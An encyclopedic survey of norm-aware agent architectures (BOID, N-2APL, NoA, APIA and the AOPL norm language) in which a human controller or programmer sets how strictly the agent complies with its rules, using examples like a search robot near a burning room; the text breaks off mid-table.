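# Norm-aware AI agents whose compliance a human controller can set and later change

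## Norms, compliance and the controller's setting

A norm-aware agent is a computer program, often one that runs a robot, that keeps an explicit record of the rules that apply to it and can plan to follow or break them. Most research on these agents has aimed to make them comply. A smaller body of work lets a human controller set how strictly the agent complies, and some designs let the controller change that setting while the agent is operating.

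Designs for norm-aware agents differ mainly in how they divide the decision to depart from a rule among the rule-writers, the agent's program and a human operator. For example, a search robot in a burning building could reach an injured person soonest by crossing a room that is on fire, but its rules forbid it to enter. The rule-writers might have provided for this case in advance. The robot's program might weigh the delay of going round against the seriousness of the breach. Or an operator, who can see things that neither the rule-writers nor the program took into account, might set the robot to treat its rules less strictly for the next ten minutes.

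### Norms and their exceptions

A norm is a rule that, under stated conditions, requires an action (an obligation), forbids it (a prohibition) or allows it (a permission). Logicians have long defined these notions in terms of one another, in a scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back to Ockham and Leibniz. If O(p) means "p is obligatory", then p is forbidden when O(not-p) holds, permitted when O(not-p) does not hold, and optional when neither O(p) nor O(not-p) holds. Obligation resembles necessity in these respects, but whatever is necessary is true, while people and programs can leave an obligation unmet, and only for that reason does the question of how strictly to comply arise.

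In the logicians' scheme, everything that is not forbidden is permitted. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) makes the same assumption. But people who write norms for a robot leave things out, and a designer may want the robot to notice the gaps. *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, 2024) therefore classifies an action as expressly permitted if the norms allow it, non-compliant if they forbid it, and underspecified if they do neither. Leaving out an action that the norms require is also non-compliant. A cautious robot can then prefer a corridor that its norms expressly allow it to use over a storeroom that they don't mention.

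A program also needs more detail than a notice on a door provides. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues use Crawford and Ostrom's five-part format, which states whom the norm applies to, whether it is a "must", a "must not" or a "may", what it is about, when it applies, and what follows from a breach. In the burning building, the search robot must not enter a room when there is an active fire in it, or else it incurs a penalty of a set number of points. The program can use this penalty to weigh a breach.

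Inclezan and her co-authors use this norm as an example and add an exception. Normally the robot must not enter a room with an active fire, but the prohibition does not apply while it is wearing protective equipment. They write both statements in AOPL, a formal norm language, with a third that gives the exception priority. The word "normally" marks a defeasible norm, which admits exceptions, unlike a strict norm. In the test building used in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025), the robot may not use its badge more than three times, and no other rule relaxes this limit.

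A strict norm has no exceptions and a defeasible norm has some, but Tummala and Inclezan's agent can break either kind. A robot that walks into the fire without protective equipment breaks a defeasible norm, just as one that uses the badge a fourth time breaks a strict norm. If the robot wears the equipment, it breaks no norm, because that case is an exception.

### Preventing a breach or attaching a cost to it

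Designers can make it impossible for an agent to break a norm, or they can leave it possible and attach consequences. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) calls the first approach regimented and the second regulated. A regimented robot cannot enter the burning room, either because the door will not open for it or because its program deletes every plan that involves going in. A regulated robot can enter but may be sanctioned for it.

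Regimentation guarantees compliance, but Shams and colleagues object that it takes away most of the agent's autonomy, and that an agent may sometimes do better to break a norm that would otherwise put an important goal, or a more important norm, out of reach. The injured person behind the burning room is one such case. Sanctions influence the agent less when a breach is less likely to be noticed. In one framework that Yan and colleagues review, the agent multiplies the severity of the sanction by the probability of detection, then compares the expected result of a breach with that of complying. Sanctions can also have exceptions. Yan and colleagues give the example of a fine for missing a deadline that does not apply in an emergency, which leaves the norm itself unchanged.

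In most designs with an adjustable setting, the penalty for breaching a norm is a number that the program uses to compare plans before the robot acts. Tummala and Inclezan score breaches from 1 to 3 by severity. They also offer an emergency mode in which time takes priority over penalties, so a robot in that mode would choose a plan that saved a minute however many penalty points it incurred. They therefore add an outright ban on plans that breach norms protecting human life, which applies even in an emergency. A hard limit is a norm that stays binding in every mode the controller can choose. Whether this ban is a hard limit depends on who can edit the program, because Tummala and Inclezan allow controllers or policy makers to replace it with an instruction to minimize harm in dilemmas where every available plan harms somebody.

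### Agents that can use a norm

Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, sort agents by what they can do with norms. A norm-unaware agent doesn't represent norms, so something outside it has to keep it within bounds. A norm-aware agent can decide whether to comply based on how the norms fit its goals, the penalties and the likelihood of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help make and revise norms by reasoning about the values each norm supports. In the burning room example, a norm-unaware robot has to be kept out by a locked door, a norm-aware robot can work out the penalty it would risk by going in, and a value-aware robot can propose an exception to the norm when a life is at stake.

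Winikoff and colleagues want a norm-aware agent to be able to break a norm knowingly, comply by adding steps to its plan, and choose a different plan because of the norm. The robot might go in anyway, fetch protective equipment first, or take a longer route. Of the seven earlier approaches they compared, five allowed a deliberate breach and none could add steps to comply.

How an agent can use a norm depends on its architecture, that is, what it stores and how it turns observations and stored information into actions. The best-known architecture is belief-desire-intention (BDI). Beliefs are the agent's information about the world (there is a fire in room 2), desires are the goals it could pursue (reach the injured person), and intentions are the goals and plans it is currently carrying out. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each labelled with the goal it serves and the circumstances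 in which it applies. When a goal comes up, the agent looks for plans that serve it, checks which of them apply given its beliefs, picks one and starts on it. It repeats these steps for each smaller goal within the plan.

Norms can enter that cycle at several points. Most of the BDI designs in Yan and colleagues' survey regiment norms, for instance by filtering out forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A few mark the steps that violate norms, rank the plans and take the one that breaks the norms least. These checks happen as each choice comes up, and Winikoff and colleagues point out that the usual BDI platforms do not look ahead. The program can handle "Do not enter a burning room" by checking the action itself, but "Do not end up cut off by the fire" is much harder because the agent would have to know where a plan leads before starting it.

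A planner looks ahead by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It needs a description of both, and a list of possible actions with the conditions each requires and the changes each brings about. If the program also counts norm breaches along each sequence, it can compare whole plans before the robot moves. Tummala and Inclezan ran their planner on fourteen layouts of a nine-room building, once minimizing penalties before time and once minimizing time before penalties. In one layout the first setting produced a plan of ten steps and the second a plan of three. In eight of the fourteen, the two plans were equally long. A compliance setting makes a difference only where the norms get in the way of the goal, which happened in fewer than half the layouts in this small test.

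### Four things a controller can change

An operator has different ways to make the robot cross the burning room, and they are worth distinguishing because the robot may take the same path in each case.

One way is to change the norms. The operator deletes the prohibition or adds an exception, so going in is no longer a breach. According to Kampik and colleagues, designers in practice revise the norms and then either restart the system or rely on agents that can replan under the new ones. An agent halfway through a plan has to check that the rest of the plan still complies, and an agent that has learned how to reach a goal has to check what it learned.

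The operator can also leave the norms alone and change the weight they carry. In a disaster-response example from Shams and colleagues, the agent scores a plan by adding up the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting a penalty for each norm it violates. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18, while failing to stop water distribution after poison is detected carries a penalty of 10. Suppose there is time for only one goal, and the hospital plan would keep the water running through a poison alarm. The hospital plan then scores 25 − 10 = 15 and the camp plan 18, so the agent organises the camp. If a controller halves the penalty, the hospital plan scores 20 and the agent chooses it. The norm is unchanged, but the agent now distributes water that may be poisoned. A compliance mode is a named setting that fixes this sort of trade-off, so a controller can select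 one without adjusting individual numbers. The agent's action still counts as a violation, and Tummala and Inclezan's program lists which norm the robot broke at which step, a record that would be empty if the operator had deleted the norm.

The operator might change the robot's goal by sending it to a different casualty, or only as far as the door. This leaves the norms and their weight unchanged. The architecture that Shams and colleagues propose allows for such a change because, when something interrupts a plan, the agent starts again from its current situation with whatever goals and norms then apply.

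Last, the operator can change which actions need approval, so that the robot stops before those actions and waits for the operator to allow or refuse them. Kampik and colleagues distinguish three roles for the human. A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, a human on the loop intervenes in the design and monitors the operation, and a human in command oversees the whole system and decides when and how to use it. Approval puts the operator in the loop. Choosing a compliance mode is closer to being in command, since the operator sets the terms and the program makes the individual choices. This takes much less of the operator's attention, but nobody looks at each breach before it happens.

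### Why make compliance adjustable

Researchers most often cite emergencies as the reason to let a controller set an agent's compliance. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes agents whose controller can switch their mode during a task. Glaze and Inclezan have in mind time-sensitive rescues and robots under water, in mines or on Mars, and they expect controllers to switch modes sparingly.

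For foreseeable emergencies, writing exceptions into the norms seems better than having a controller loosen compliance. If a robot should enter burning rooms to save lives, its designers can include that in the norm. But Kampik and colleagues argue that designers cannot anticipate everything in a changing environment, and an adjustable setting is useful for the cases they miss. The drawback is that a mode that lowers the priority of norms in general affects more than the norm at issue. If a controller uses it so that a robot can cross one room during a fire, the rules on contaminated rooms and badges loosen too, unless someone has marked certain norms as hard limits beforehand.

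Norms also differ from place to place. Kampik's group gives the example of a vaccination programme in which each country has its own rules on who may have which vaccine, and officials revise those rules when a new variant appears. An agent that serves patients on both sides of a border has to work under both countries' rules. This is a good argument for being able to change the norms, but a much weaker one for letting anyone change how much weight the agent gives them.

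The remaining reason for making compliance adjustable is to help people who draft rules see what happens when the rules are broken. Winikoff and colleagues recall that people broke COVID lockdowns because they felt they had to see their families. With an adjustable agent, a policy maker can, without harming anyone, test the same draft rules on a cautious simulated person and a reckless one, and rewrite the rules if the outcome is bad. Tummala and Inclezan's experiments measured computing time and the quality of plans, so they leave open whether the modes resemble real people.

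### Controllability, predictability and autonomy

An adjustable setting affects how well people can steer an agent, how well they can predict its actions, and how much it decides for itself. All three have standard definitions, though the third definition needs some changes.

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. Even when the control is a simple switch, the operator needs to see the system's state to know when to use it. An operator who cannot tell that the robot is standing outside a burning room, for example, will not know to use the switch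 then. ISO/IEC allow the controller to be another machine, but in the designs discussed here it is a human.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adopts an ISO/IEC definition of predictability as what lets people make reliable assumptions about an outcome. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an attempt to build a scale for a separate matter, people's sense that they can predict a system. The researchers first asked 20 crowdworkers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most brought up predictability unprompted. They then asked another 20 what it means to feel able to predict how such a system behaves. One participant explained it as the system "following a set of rules", so that the same input should always produce the same output. An adjustable agent can violate that expectation. A firefighter who knows the robot's norms and has watched it go around burning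 rooms all morning will expect it to go around the next one. If the operator has since changed the mode, the firefighter will be wrong, even though the operator may have predicted the robot's path correctly.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such constraints is heteronomous, so by this standard every agent with a controller is heteronomous. Researchers on norms generally mean something weaker. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), which is about simulated characters run by language models, counts an agent as more autonomous because it can choose whether to comply with the norms it is aware of. In this sense autonomy comes in degrees, and a compliance mode affects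 it in two opposite ways. The controller takes over deciding how much the norms should count. The program still decides which norm to break and where, and a looser mode gives it more breaches to choose from.

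## Agents that weigh norms by a fixed rule: BOID and N-2APL

In the early designs for norm-aware agents, the programmer set a rule for how the agent would choose between a norm and its other aims, and the rule did not change while the program ran. BOID and N-2APL are two such designs, and agents built on either can knowingly break a norm. BOID ranks whole classes of motives, so that every obligation outranks every desire, or the reverse. N-2APL ranks individual goals and sanctions, and also accounts for how much time the agent has.

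### BOID: which motive comes first

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations to the belief-desire-intention model. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each of which is a separate component of the program. Obligations are motives that come from outside the agent, such as norms and commitments to other people, while desires come from within. Broersen and colleagues meant the architecture for an agent with more motives than it can act on, so its main problem is choosing which to follow.

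Each component holds rules of the form a → w, meaning "if a, then w". The agent starts with a set E containing its observations, which no rule can override. A rule a → w applies if a is in E and the negation of w is not. When several rules apply, the program uses the one with the highest priority and adds its conclusion to E. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new. An earlier rule can block a later one by adding the opposite conclusion to E, so the order in which the program consults the components settles conflicts between them. A planner then works out how to carry out what is in the final set.

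Four components can be put in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that start with beliefs, because an agent that consulted its desires first would be prone to wishful thinking. In their example, such an agent wants a long vacation, knows that it can't get time off work, and concludes that it is going on vacation anyway. They write each order using the components' initials. An agent is "social" if obligations come before desires (BOID, BODI and BIOD) and "selfish" if desires come before obligations (BDOI, BDIO and BIDO).

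One of their test cases is a business trip. The agent intends to go to a conference and believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight. If it goes, it is obliged not to spend too much, which after an expensive flight means staying in a cheap hotel, but it would like a better one. The table shows how a social agent and a selfish agent handle this conflict.

| Component consulted | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
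|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Third component | Obligation: keep the cost down | Desire: stay in a better hotel |
| Beliefs again | This means a cheap hotel | Nothing to add |
| Fourth component | No room for the desire for a better hotel | No room for the obligation to keep the cost down |

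The two agents have the same information and norm, and differ only in the order of the last two letters. Neither considers how much better the better hotel is or how far over budget it would be, so a selfish agent would overspend by a thousand euros as readily as by ten.

A "social" agent does not always comply, either, because the label only means that its obligations come before its desires. Suppose a social agent has an obligation to visit its mother-in-law this weekend but has already decided to go to a conference. A BOID agent makes the visit, but a BIOD agent goes to the conference because its intentions come before its obligations. Broersen and colleagues note that a social agent can break an obligation because of an earlier intention. Yan and colleagues' claim that BOID's socially responsible agents always choose actions that fulfil their obligations is therefore too strong for the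 BIOD order.

Ranking whole components is also crude. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, concede that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires, and other desires above other obligations. A search robot might rank a ban on entering burning rooms above saving time, but rank saving time above a rule to close every door behind it. They propose splitting the components into smaller ones and ordering those. This works, but a programmer who splits them far enough ends up ranking individual rules, and "social" and "selfish" no longer describe the agent.

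The programmer may also leave the order incomplete, for instance by putting desires first without ranking obligations against intentions. The agent can then reach several different sets of conclusions, and an extra component has to choose one. Broersen and colleagues have the agent work out each set in full before choosing, because the consequences of a choice can matter more than the choice itself. In an example they take from earlier work, Al has promised a task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris. Letting Bob down may be trivial, but another norm requires Al to warn Bob if Al isn't going to do the task, and failing to warn him would damage Al's reputation. Al therefore needs to consider the warning before deciding whose task to do. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose among the completed sets, including at random, and say that all have drawbacks. A complete order makes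 the agent easier to predict, because the same inputs always lead to the same set.

### N-2APL: sanctions and deadlines

N-2APL is a programming language for agents that belong to an organisation with norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, assume that the organisation monitors its agents, tells each one which norms currently apply to it, and imposes a sanction for every breach. In their main example, an agent assigned a paper to review for a scientific conference must return the review before the notification date or go on a blacklist. The agent receives this obligation as a message that specifies who must act, what they must bring about, the deadline and the sanction for failing. A prohibition specifies the agent, the state to avoid and the sanction, but has no deadline.

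The agent then chooses its plans as follows.

1. It adopts the obligation as a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction, so the agent writes the review to stay off the blacklist and not because it values reviews. It stores prohibitions separately and ranks them by their sanctions too.
2. It finds a plan for each goal. The programmer has specified how long each plan takes and which plans need the agent's undivided attention. A reviewer can eat a sandwich on a train while reviewing a paper, but can't review two papers at once.
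3. It sorts the plans from highest to lowest priority, using a ranking of goals and sanctions that the programmer has supplied.
4. It takes each plan in turn and checks whether the plan would bring about a prohibited state. If the prohibition ranks above the plan's goal, the agent drops the plan. If the goal ranks higher, the agent keeps the plan and accepts the sanction.
5. It checks the time. A plan fits if its starting time plus the time it still needs is no later than its deadline. If the plan needs undivided attention, the agent puts it in a queue ordered by deadline, and keeps it only if every plan in the queue can still finish on time.

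The agent goes through this procedure whenever it considers a new plan, so something urgent can displace work that it had already scheduled.

Suppose it is noon and the agent has two reviews to write, each needing its undivided attention. One is for a major conference, takes three hours and is due at 5 p.m. The other is for a small workshop, takes two hours and is due at 6 p.m. The agent can finish the conference review at 3 p.m. and the workshop review at 5 p.m., so it plans to write both. Before it starts, a family emergency comes up that needs three hours of its undivided attention by 4 p.m. The programmer has ranked family emergencies highest, then staying off the conference's blacklist, then staying off the workshop's.

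The agent schedules the emergency from noon to 3 p.m. It then tries to add the conference review, which would now finish at 6 p.m., an hour late. It drops that review and accepts being blacklisted by the conference. The workshop review still fits between 3 p.m. and 5 p.m., so the agent writes it. Meeting the less important obligation after breaking the more important one is rational here, because skipping the workshop review would not have let the agent finish the conference review on time.

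If the programmer had ranked both blacklists above the emergency, the agent would have written both reviews and not dealt with the emergency. Alechina and colleagues borrow BOID's labels, calling an agent social if it ranks all its obligations above its own goals and selfish if it does the opposite.

The agent does not try to write the conference review once the deadline has passed. Alechina and colleagues treat deadlines as hard because, they argue, the sanction will follow anyway once an obligation is overdue, so the agent gains nothing by carrying on. A conference organiser might still want a review that arrives an hour late, but a goal of avoiding a sanction can't represent the value of a late review. An organisation that wanted late reviews would have to issue a second obligation with its own deadline and sanction.

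Prohibitions work in much the same way. A search robot written in N-2APL could have a plan to reach an injured person through a burning room, and a prohibition on entering that room. The sanction for entering is withdrawal from service. If the programmer has ranked reaching the person above staying in service, the robot goes in. It doesn't estimate its chance of being caught, because in this model the sanction follows every breach.

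### What the agent's choice guarantees

An ideal agent would always find the best set of plans, which Alechina and colleagues define as the set with the greatest total value or, if the plans are only ranked, the one with the most high-priority plans. They prove that finding this set is hard even when all the deadlines are the same, because the problem then amounts to packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. That problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the number of items grows.

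They therefore settle for a weaker standard, under which the agent may leave out a plan only if it could not finish the plan on time even by doing nothing else, the plan clashes with others of the same or higher priority, or it violates a prohibition of the same or higher priority. They prove that an N-2APL agent always meets this standard, and that the time it needs to choose its plans grows at most with the square of the number of plans.

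An agent that meets the weaker standard can carry out fewer plans than it had time for. In one of their examples, three plans have equal priority, and the agent has time either for the first alone or for the other two together. Doing two is plainly better, but an agent that does only the first still meets the standard.

The proof also requires that a higher-ranked item outweigh any number of lower-ranked ones. An N-2APL robot would break ten minor norms to achieve a goal that ranked just above each of them, even if a person would consider the ten breaches together far worse than missing the goal. The disaster-response agent of Shams and colleagues subtracts numerical penalties from the value of its goals, so small breaches can add up. Alechina and colleagues deliberately avoid such sums. They think it reasonable to say that a late review for a major conference is worse than one for a workshop,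 but not that it is exactly as bad as two late workshop reviews.

Choosing by the weaker standard would also become intractable if prohibitions could have deadlines, as in "do not enter this room before 3 p.m.", so N-2APL treats every prohibition as permanent. Plans that need undivided attention for only some of their steps cause problems too. Unless the agent knows how long each step takes, it may commit to plans that it later has to abandon, and if it does know, working out a schedule becomes intractable. All these proofs take the programmer's ranking as given, so an agent that ranks workshop reviews above family emergencies is just as rational by this standard as one that does the opposite.

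### NoA: from filtering actions to labelling them

NoA is a normative architecture for agents that carry out contracts. Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) applied it to automated business transactions, where trust depends on each side keeping its agreements. Obligations give a NoA agent a reason to act.

In the original version, the agent filtered out every prohibited action before it chose what to do. A search robot built this way, if prohibited from crossing burning rooms, would never consider crossing one. If the only route to someone it was obliged to reach went through the fire, it would have no action left that met the obligation. An N-2APL agent also drops plans that break a prohibition, but only if the prohibition ranks at least as high as the goal.

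A later version keeps the prohibited actions and labels them. According to Yan and colleagues, the agent can use these labels when deciding whether to commit a breach. The robot would still have the route through the fire as an option, marked with the norm it would break, and could recognise that every way of meeting its obligation involved a breach. The programmer would still have to supply a rule to determine which norm takes priority, such as a ranking like N-2APL's.

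### Adopting norms that arrive at run time

A robot may also encounter norms that its programmer never saw. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a rescue robot that joins different teams, each with its own rules. One team may let it clear rubble on its own, while another requires human supervision. A team searching a building may require each robot to report that it has surveyed a room before it moves to the next, so that nobody searches the room twice.

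If the robot is given an extra goal of reporting surveyed rooms, its existing rule for exploring the building may still send it into the next room before it reports. Few agent programming languages let a programmer specify, as part of a goal, that one action must come before another. One earlier approach, which Yan and colleagues review, edits the agent's library of plans, adding plans to meet new obligations and suppressing plans that contain forbidden actions.

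Van Riemsdijk's group instead leaves the robot's decision procedure unchanged and adds a layer on top. They write norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always, and translate each norm into rules that the program can check one action at a time. For the reporting norm, the program keeps a marker that means "waiting for the report". While the marker is on, the robot may not go to another room. Sending the report turns the marker off.

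van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, set out how this layer picks an action. If the robot's own decision procedure would choose something that complies with the norms, the robot does that. Only if nothing it would choose complies may the layer insert another action that does, which can include waiting for a step. A robot that has just surveyed a room and wants to move on finds the move forbidden, so the layer can insert the report, after which the robot is free to go. With no norms in force, the robot behaves much as it did before. The reporting norm only fixes an order, however, and a robot that stood in the surveyed room for ever would comply with it too.

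Sometimes no action complies with every norm. In another of their examples, a care robot must leave a patient's room immediately when the family comes in, and must hold a device immediately when the physician asks. If both happen at once, the robot stops. This is acceptable under their weaker definition of compliance, because the robot has taken no action that breaks a norm. The family and the physician would both say it had failed them, and the stronger definition does count stopping as a breach.

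They prove that a robot complies in the stronger sense exactly when it never reaches a state in which its norms conflict with one another or with what it is able to do. Norms that only forbid particular actions are always safe, since the robot can wait. Norms that require actions are riskier, because the program doesn't look ahead and can lead the robot into a conflict that a planner might have avoided. The program also has no way to choose which norm to break. A separate part of the architecture determines whether the robot adopts a norm, and the robot follows every norm it has adopted whenever it can.

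### What a controller could change

The agent can receive new norms while it is running in all these designs except NoA, whose published account considered here covers how the agent uses norms rather than how they are revised.

In both BOID and N-2APL, the agent's attitude to norms stays fixed even when the norms change. A BOID agent updates its obligations in every cycle, but the program sets the order of its components before the first cycle. An N-2APL agent receives obligations and prohibitions as messages, but its ranking of goals and sanctions does not change during a run.

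An operator who wants a BOID search robot to treat its norms less strictly for the next ten minutes would have to stop the robot, change its social order to a selfish one and restart it. One version of the BOID prototype takes the order as four letters, so the edit is small. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes the relation between the components as "possibly dynamic", so the idea behind BOID does not rule out changing the order during a run. But the control loop published in 2001 has no step where a person could change it.

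With N-2APL, the operator could have the programmer rewrite the ranking, or ask the organisation to replace the ban on burning rooms with one that carries a milder sanction. The replacement would work without a restart if the programmer had already ranked the milder sanction below reaching the injured person. It would loosen only that ban and leave the robot equally strict about everything else, which may be what the operator wants in a fire. To loosen ten norms, though, the organisation would have to reissue all ten, and then do so again when the ten minutes were up.

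## A compliance threshold set before the task: APIA

In BOID and N-2APL, the programmer decides how the agent weighs its norms. *APIA* (Architecture for Policy-aware Intentional Agents; Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) gives that decision to a human controller, who picks a compliance mode before the agent starts its task. In the strictest mode, the agent takes only actions that its norms expressly permit, and in the loosest it ignores norms. The modes in between differ in when the agent may settle for less than full compliance.

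### Answer set programming

An APIA agent reasons by answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem in logical rules and a general-purpose program, the solver, finds the solutions. A typical rule is "a if b and not c", which means that a follows from b unless c can be derived. A rule with no conclusion is a constraint, which rules out any solution that meets all its conditions. Each consistent solution is an answer set, and a program can have none, one or many. For planning, one rule makes the solver choose exactly one action at each step, other rules describe what each action requires and changes, and a constraint rules out any sequence of actions that doesn't end at the goal. Each answer set is then a possible plan.

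*Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a suitcase with two latches, each with its own key. The suitcase unlocks when both latches are up. One latch is already up, and the agent holds the key to the other. If the plan must have one step, the only answer set has the agent open the closed latch. If it must have two steps, there are six answer sets, because the agent can take an unnecessary action before or after opening the latch, such as fetching the key it doesn't need. If the agent started with no keys, the one-step program would have no answer set, meaning that no one-step plan exists.

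### The norm language AOPL

Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, in 2008. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, still use it, for the norms of a program that schedules hospital nurses. AOPL has four basic statements about an action e, in which ¬ means "not":

- permitted(e) if condition: the agent may do e.
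- ¬permitted(e) if condition: the agent may not do e.
- obl(e) if condition: the agent must do e. Writing obl(¬e) instead obliges the agent to refrain from e.
- ¬obl(e) if condition: the agent need not do e.

These statements are strict unless the norm-writer adds a label and the word "normally", which make them defeasible. A strict statement always overrides a defeasible one that conflicts with it. The norm-writer can rank two defeasible statements by adding a preference such as prefer(d2, d1), which means that d2 overrides d1 whenever d2's condition holds.

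*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) illustrates the language with norms for military officers, most of them from Gelfond and Lobo. In the table, C is a commander and M is a mission.

| Norm | In AOPL |
|---|---|
| Officers normally may not command a mission that they authorized | d1: normally ¬permitted(command(C, M)) if authorized(C, M) |
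| Colonels normally may command a mission | d2: normally permitted(command(C, M)) if colonel(C) |
| The norm for colonels comes first | prefer(d2, d1) |
| Observers may never authorize a mission | ¬permitted(authorize(C, M)) if observer(C) |
| Officers must command a mission if a superior orders it | obl(command(C, M)) if ordered(C, M) |

A translation turns each statement into rules for the solver. Strict statements carry over almost unchanged. The defeasible norm for colonels becomes "a colonel may command the mission, provided no exception to d2 applies and nothing shows that the colonel may not". The preference becomes a rule that makes every colonel an exception to d1.

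The agent can break even a strict prohibition, whereas a constraint would eliminate every plan containing the prohibited action. Merhout and Inclezan use both in their scheduler. A constraint prevents it from leaving a shift with no nurses, while a strict norm forbids it to understaff a shift. The scheduler can therefore put one nurse on a night shift that needs three, but it counts this as a breach.

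### Classes of action

To classify an action, the solver combines the norms with the facts of the situation and computes the answer sets. Each answer set is now a possible reading of the norms in that situation. The definitions are as follows:

- An action e is expressly permitted if permitted(e) is in every answer set.
- It is non-compliant if ¬permitted(e) is in every answer set.
- It is underspecified if neither statement is in any answer set.

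A colonel who authorized a mission is expressly permitted to command it, but a major who authorized it would break a norm by commanding it. If the major did not authorize it and has no orders, commanding it is underspecified, because none of the norms applies. Obligations have no such middle category. The agent complies only if it does everything it must do and refrains from everything it must not do.

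Gelfond and Lobo originally used a broader middle category, calling an action weakly compliant if the norms did not forbid it. Inclezan proved that this category includes every expressly permitted action. A planner that prefers expressly permitted actions needs a separate label for those that are neither expressly permitted nor forbidden, so later work calls them "underspecified".

Having several answer sets is useful in planning, because it gives the agent several plans to choose from, but it is a defect in the norms. Suppose the norm-writer forgets the preference between d1 and d2. For a colonel who authorized the mission, the solver finds one answer set that permits commanding it and another that forbids it, so the action fits none of the classes. If the writer had made both norms strict, they would contradict each other and there would be no answer sets. Any statement would then be trivially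 "in every answer set", so commanding the mission would count as both expressly permitted and non-compliant. The classes work reliably only if the norms yield exactly one answer set in every situation. Tummala and Inclezan assume that they do, reasoning that an ambiguous set of norms usually reflects a drafting mistake.

Inclezan designed a way to find such mistakes before an agent acts on them. Her program links each AOPL statement to the English sentence it came from, so it can show the writer which two sentences conflict and which facts cause the conflict. It also reports gaps in the policy. If the writer forgot to mention a harmless action, an agent looking for the most compliant plan might never choose it.

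### Conflicts between permissions and obligations

Unlike the logicians' scheme, AOPL does not equate forbidding an action with obliging someone not to do it. A norm-writer who wants the two to be equivalent has to add rules to make them so. Without such rules, an agent can be obliged to do something that it is also forbidden to do. For example, a major who authorized a mission is both forbidden and obliged to command it if his superior then orders him to.

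Inclezan ranks three kinds of mismatch by how urgently the norm-writer should look at them. The most urgent is an obligation to do something forbidden, followed by an obligation to refrain from something permitted. An obligation to do something underspecified is the least urgent.

Meyer and Inclezan handle the two more urgent kinds inside the agent. They add constraints that make the norms inconsistent if either occurs, and they change the translation so that a defeasible permission or prohibition gives way to a conflicting obligation. In the major's case, the ban on commanding missions he authorized is only defeasible, so it lapses and he must take command.

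The remaining kind of mismatch is the least urgent, but it can still leave an agent unable to act. Once the ban has lapsed, the major is obliged to take command, but no norm permits him to. An agent in his place that always met its obligations and never acted without express permission would have no acceptable plan. The norm-writer could avoid this by adding a permission for every obligation.

### The control loop and the "ignore" actions

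APIA extends an earlier architecture called AIA, by Justin Blount, Gelfond and Marcello Balduccini, whose agents follow the belief-desire-intention model. An AIA agent either knows nothing of norms or treats forbidden actions as physically impossible. APIA keeps AIA's control loop:

1. The agent interprets its observations. If something is not as it expected, it works out what event it must have missed.
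2. It finds the action it intends to do next.
3. It attempts the action and records the attempt.
4. It observes the world and records what it finds.
5. It returns to the first step.

The agent uses stored plans or computes new ones. It keeps the same plan from one round of the loop to the next unless the plan proves futile, meaning it can no longer reach the goal.

Meyer and Inclezan add norms by changing the agent's goal. The controller of an AIA agent gives it a goal f, such as "Bob has been greeted". The controller of an APIA agent can instead give it the goal policy_compliant(f), which the agent achieves only if it reaches f while keeping its compliance at or above the controller's threshold.

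To check compliance, the program keeps two markers, "strong" and "weak", which are both on at the start of a plan. An action without express permission turns "strong" off, and a forbidden action turns both off. No later action can turn a marker back on, so the plan's grade is set by its worst action. If the threshold is "strong", a single action without express permission makes the plan futile, and the agent looks for another plan.

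A controller may want the agent to accept such a plan when it has nothing better. Meyer and Inclezan therefore add "ignore" actions, which waive a norm for one step without changing the world. Separate ignore actions waive the lack of express permission for an action, an express prohibition, an obligation to act, and an obligation to refrain. If the agent performs the right waiver together with the action, the markers stay on. A forbidden action needs two waivers because it also lacks permission.

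### The permission modes and the obligation modes

The compliance mode fixes which waivers the agent may use and whether it must use as few as possible. There are six modes for permissions and prohibitions:

| Permission mode | Takes underspecified actions | Takes forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Never | Never |
| Cautious | Only if it has to | Never |
| Subordinate | Freely | Never |
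| Best effort | Only if it has to | Only if it has no better plan |
| Subordinate when possible | Freely | Only if it has to |
| Utilitarian | Freely | Freely |

The controller sets the mode for obligations separately, from a list of five:

| Obligation mode | Obligations to act | Obligations to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Always meets them | Always meets them |
| Permit omissions | Meets them if it can | Always meets them |
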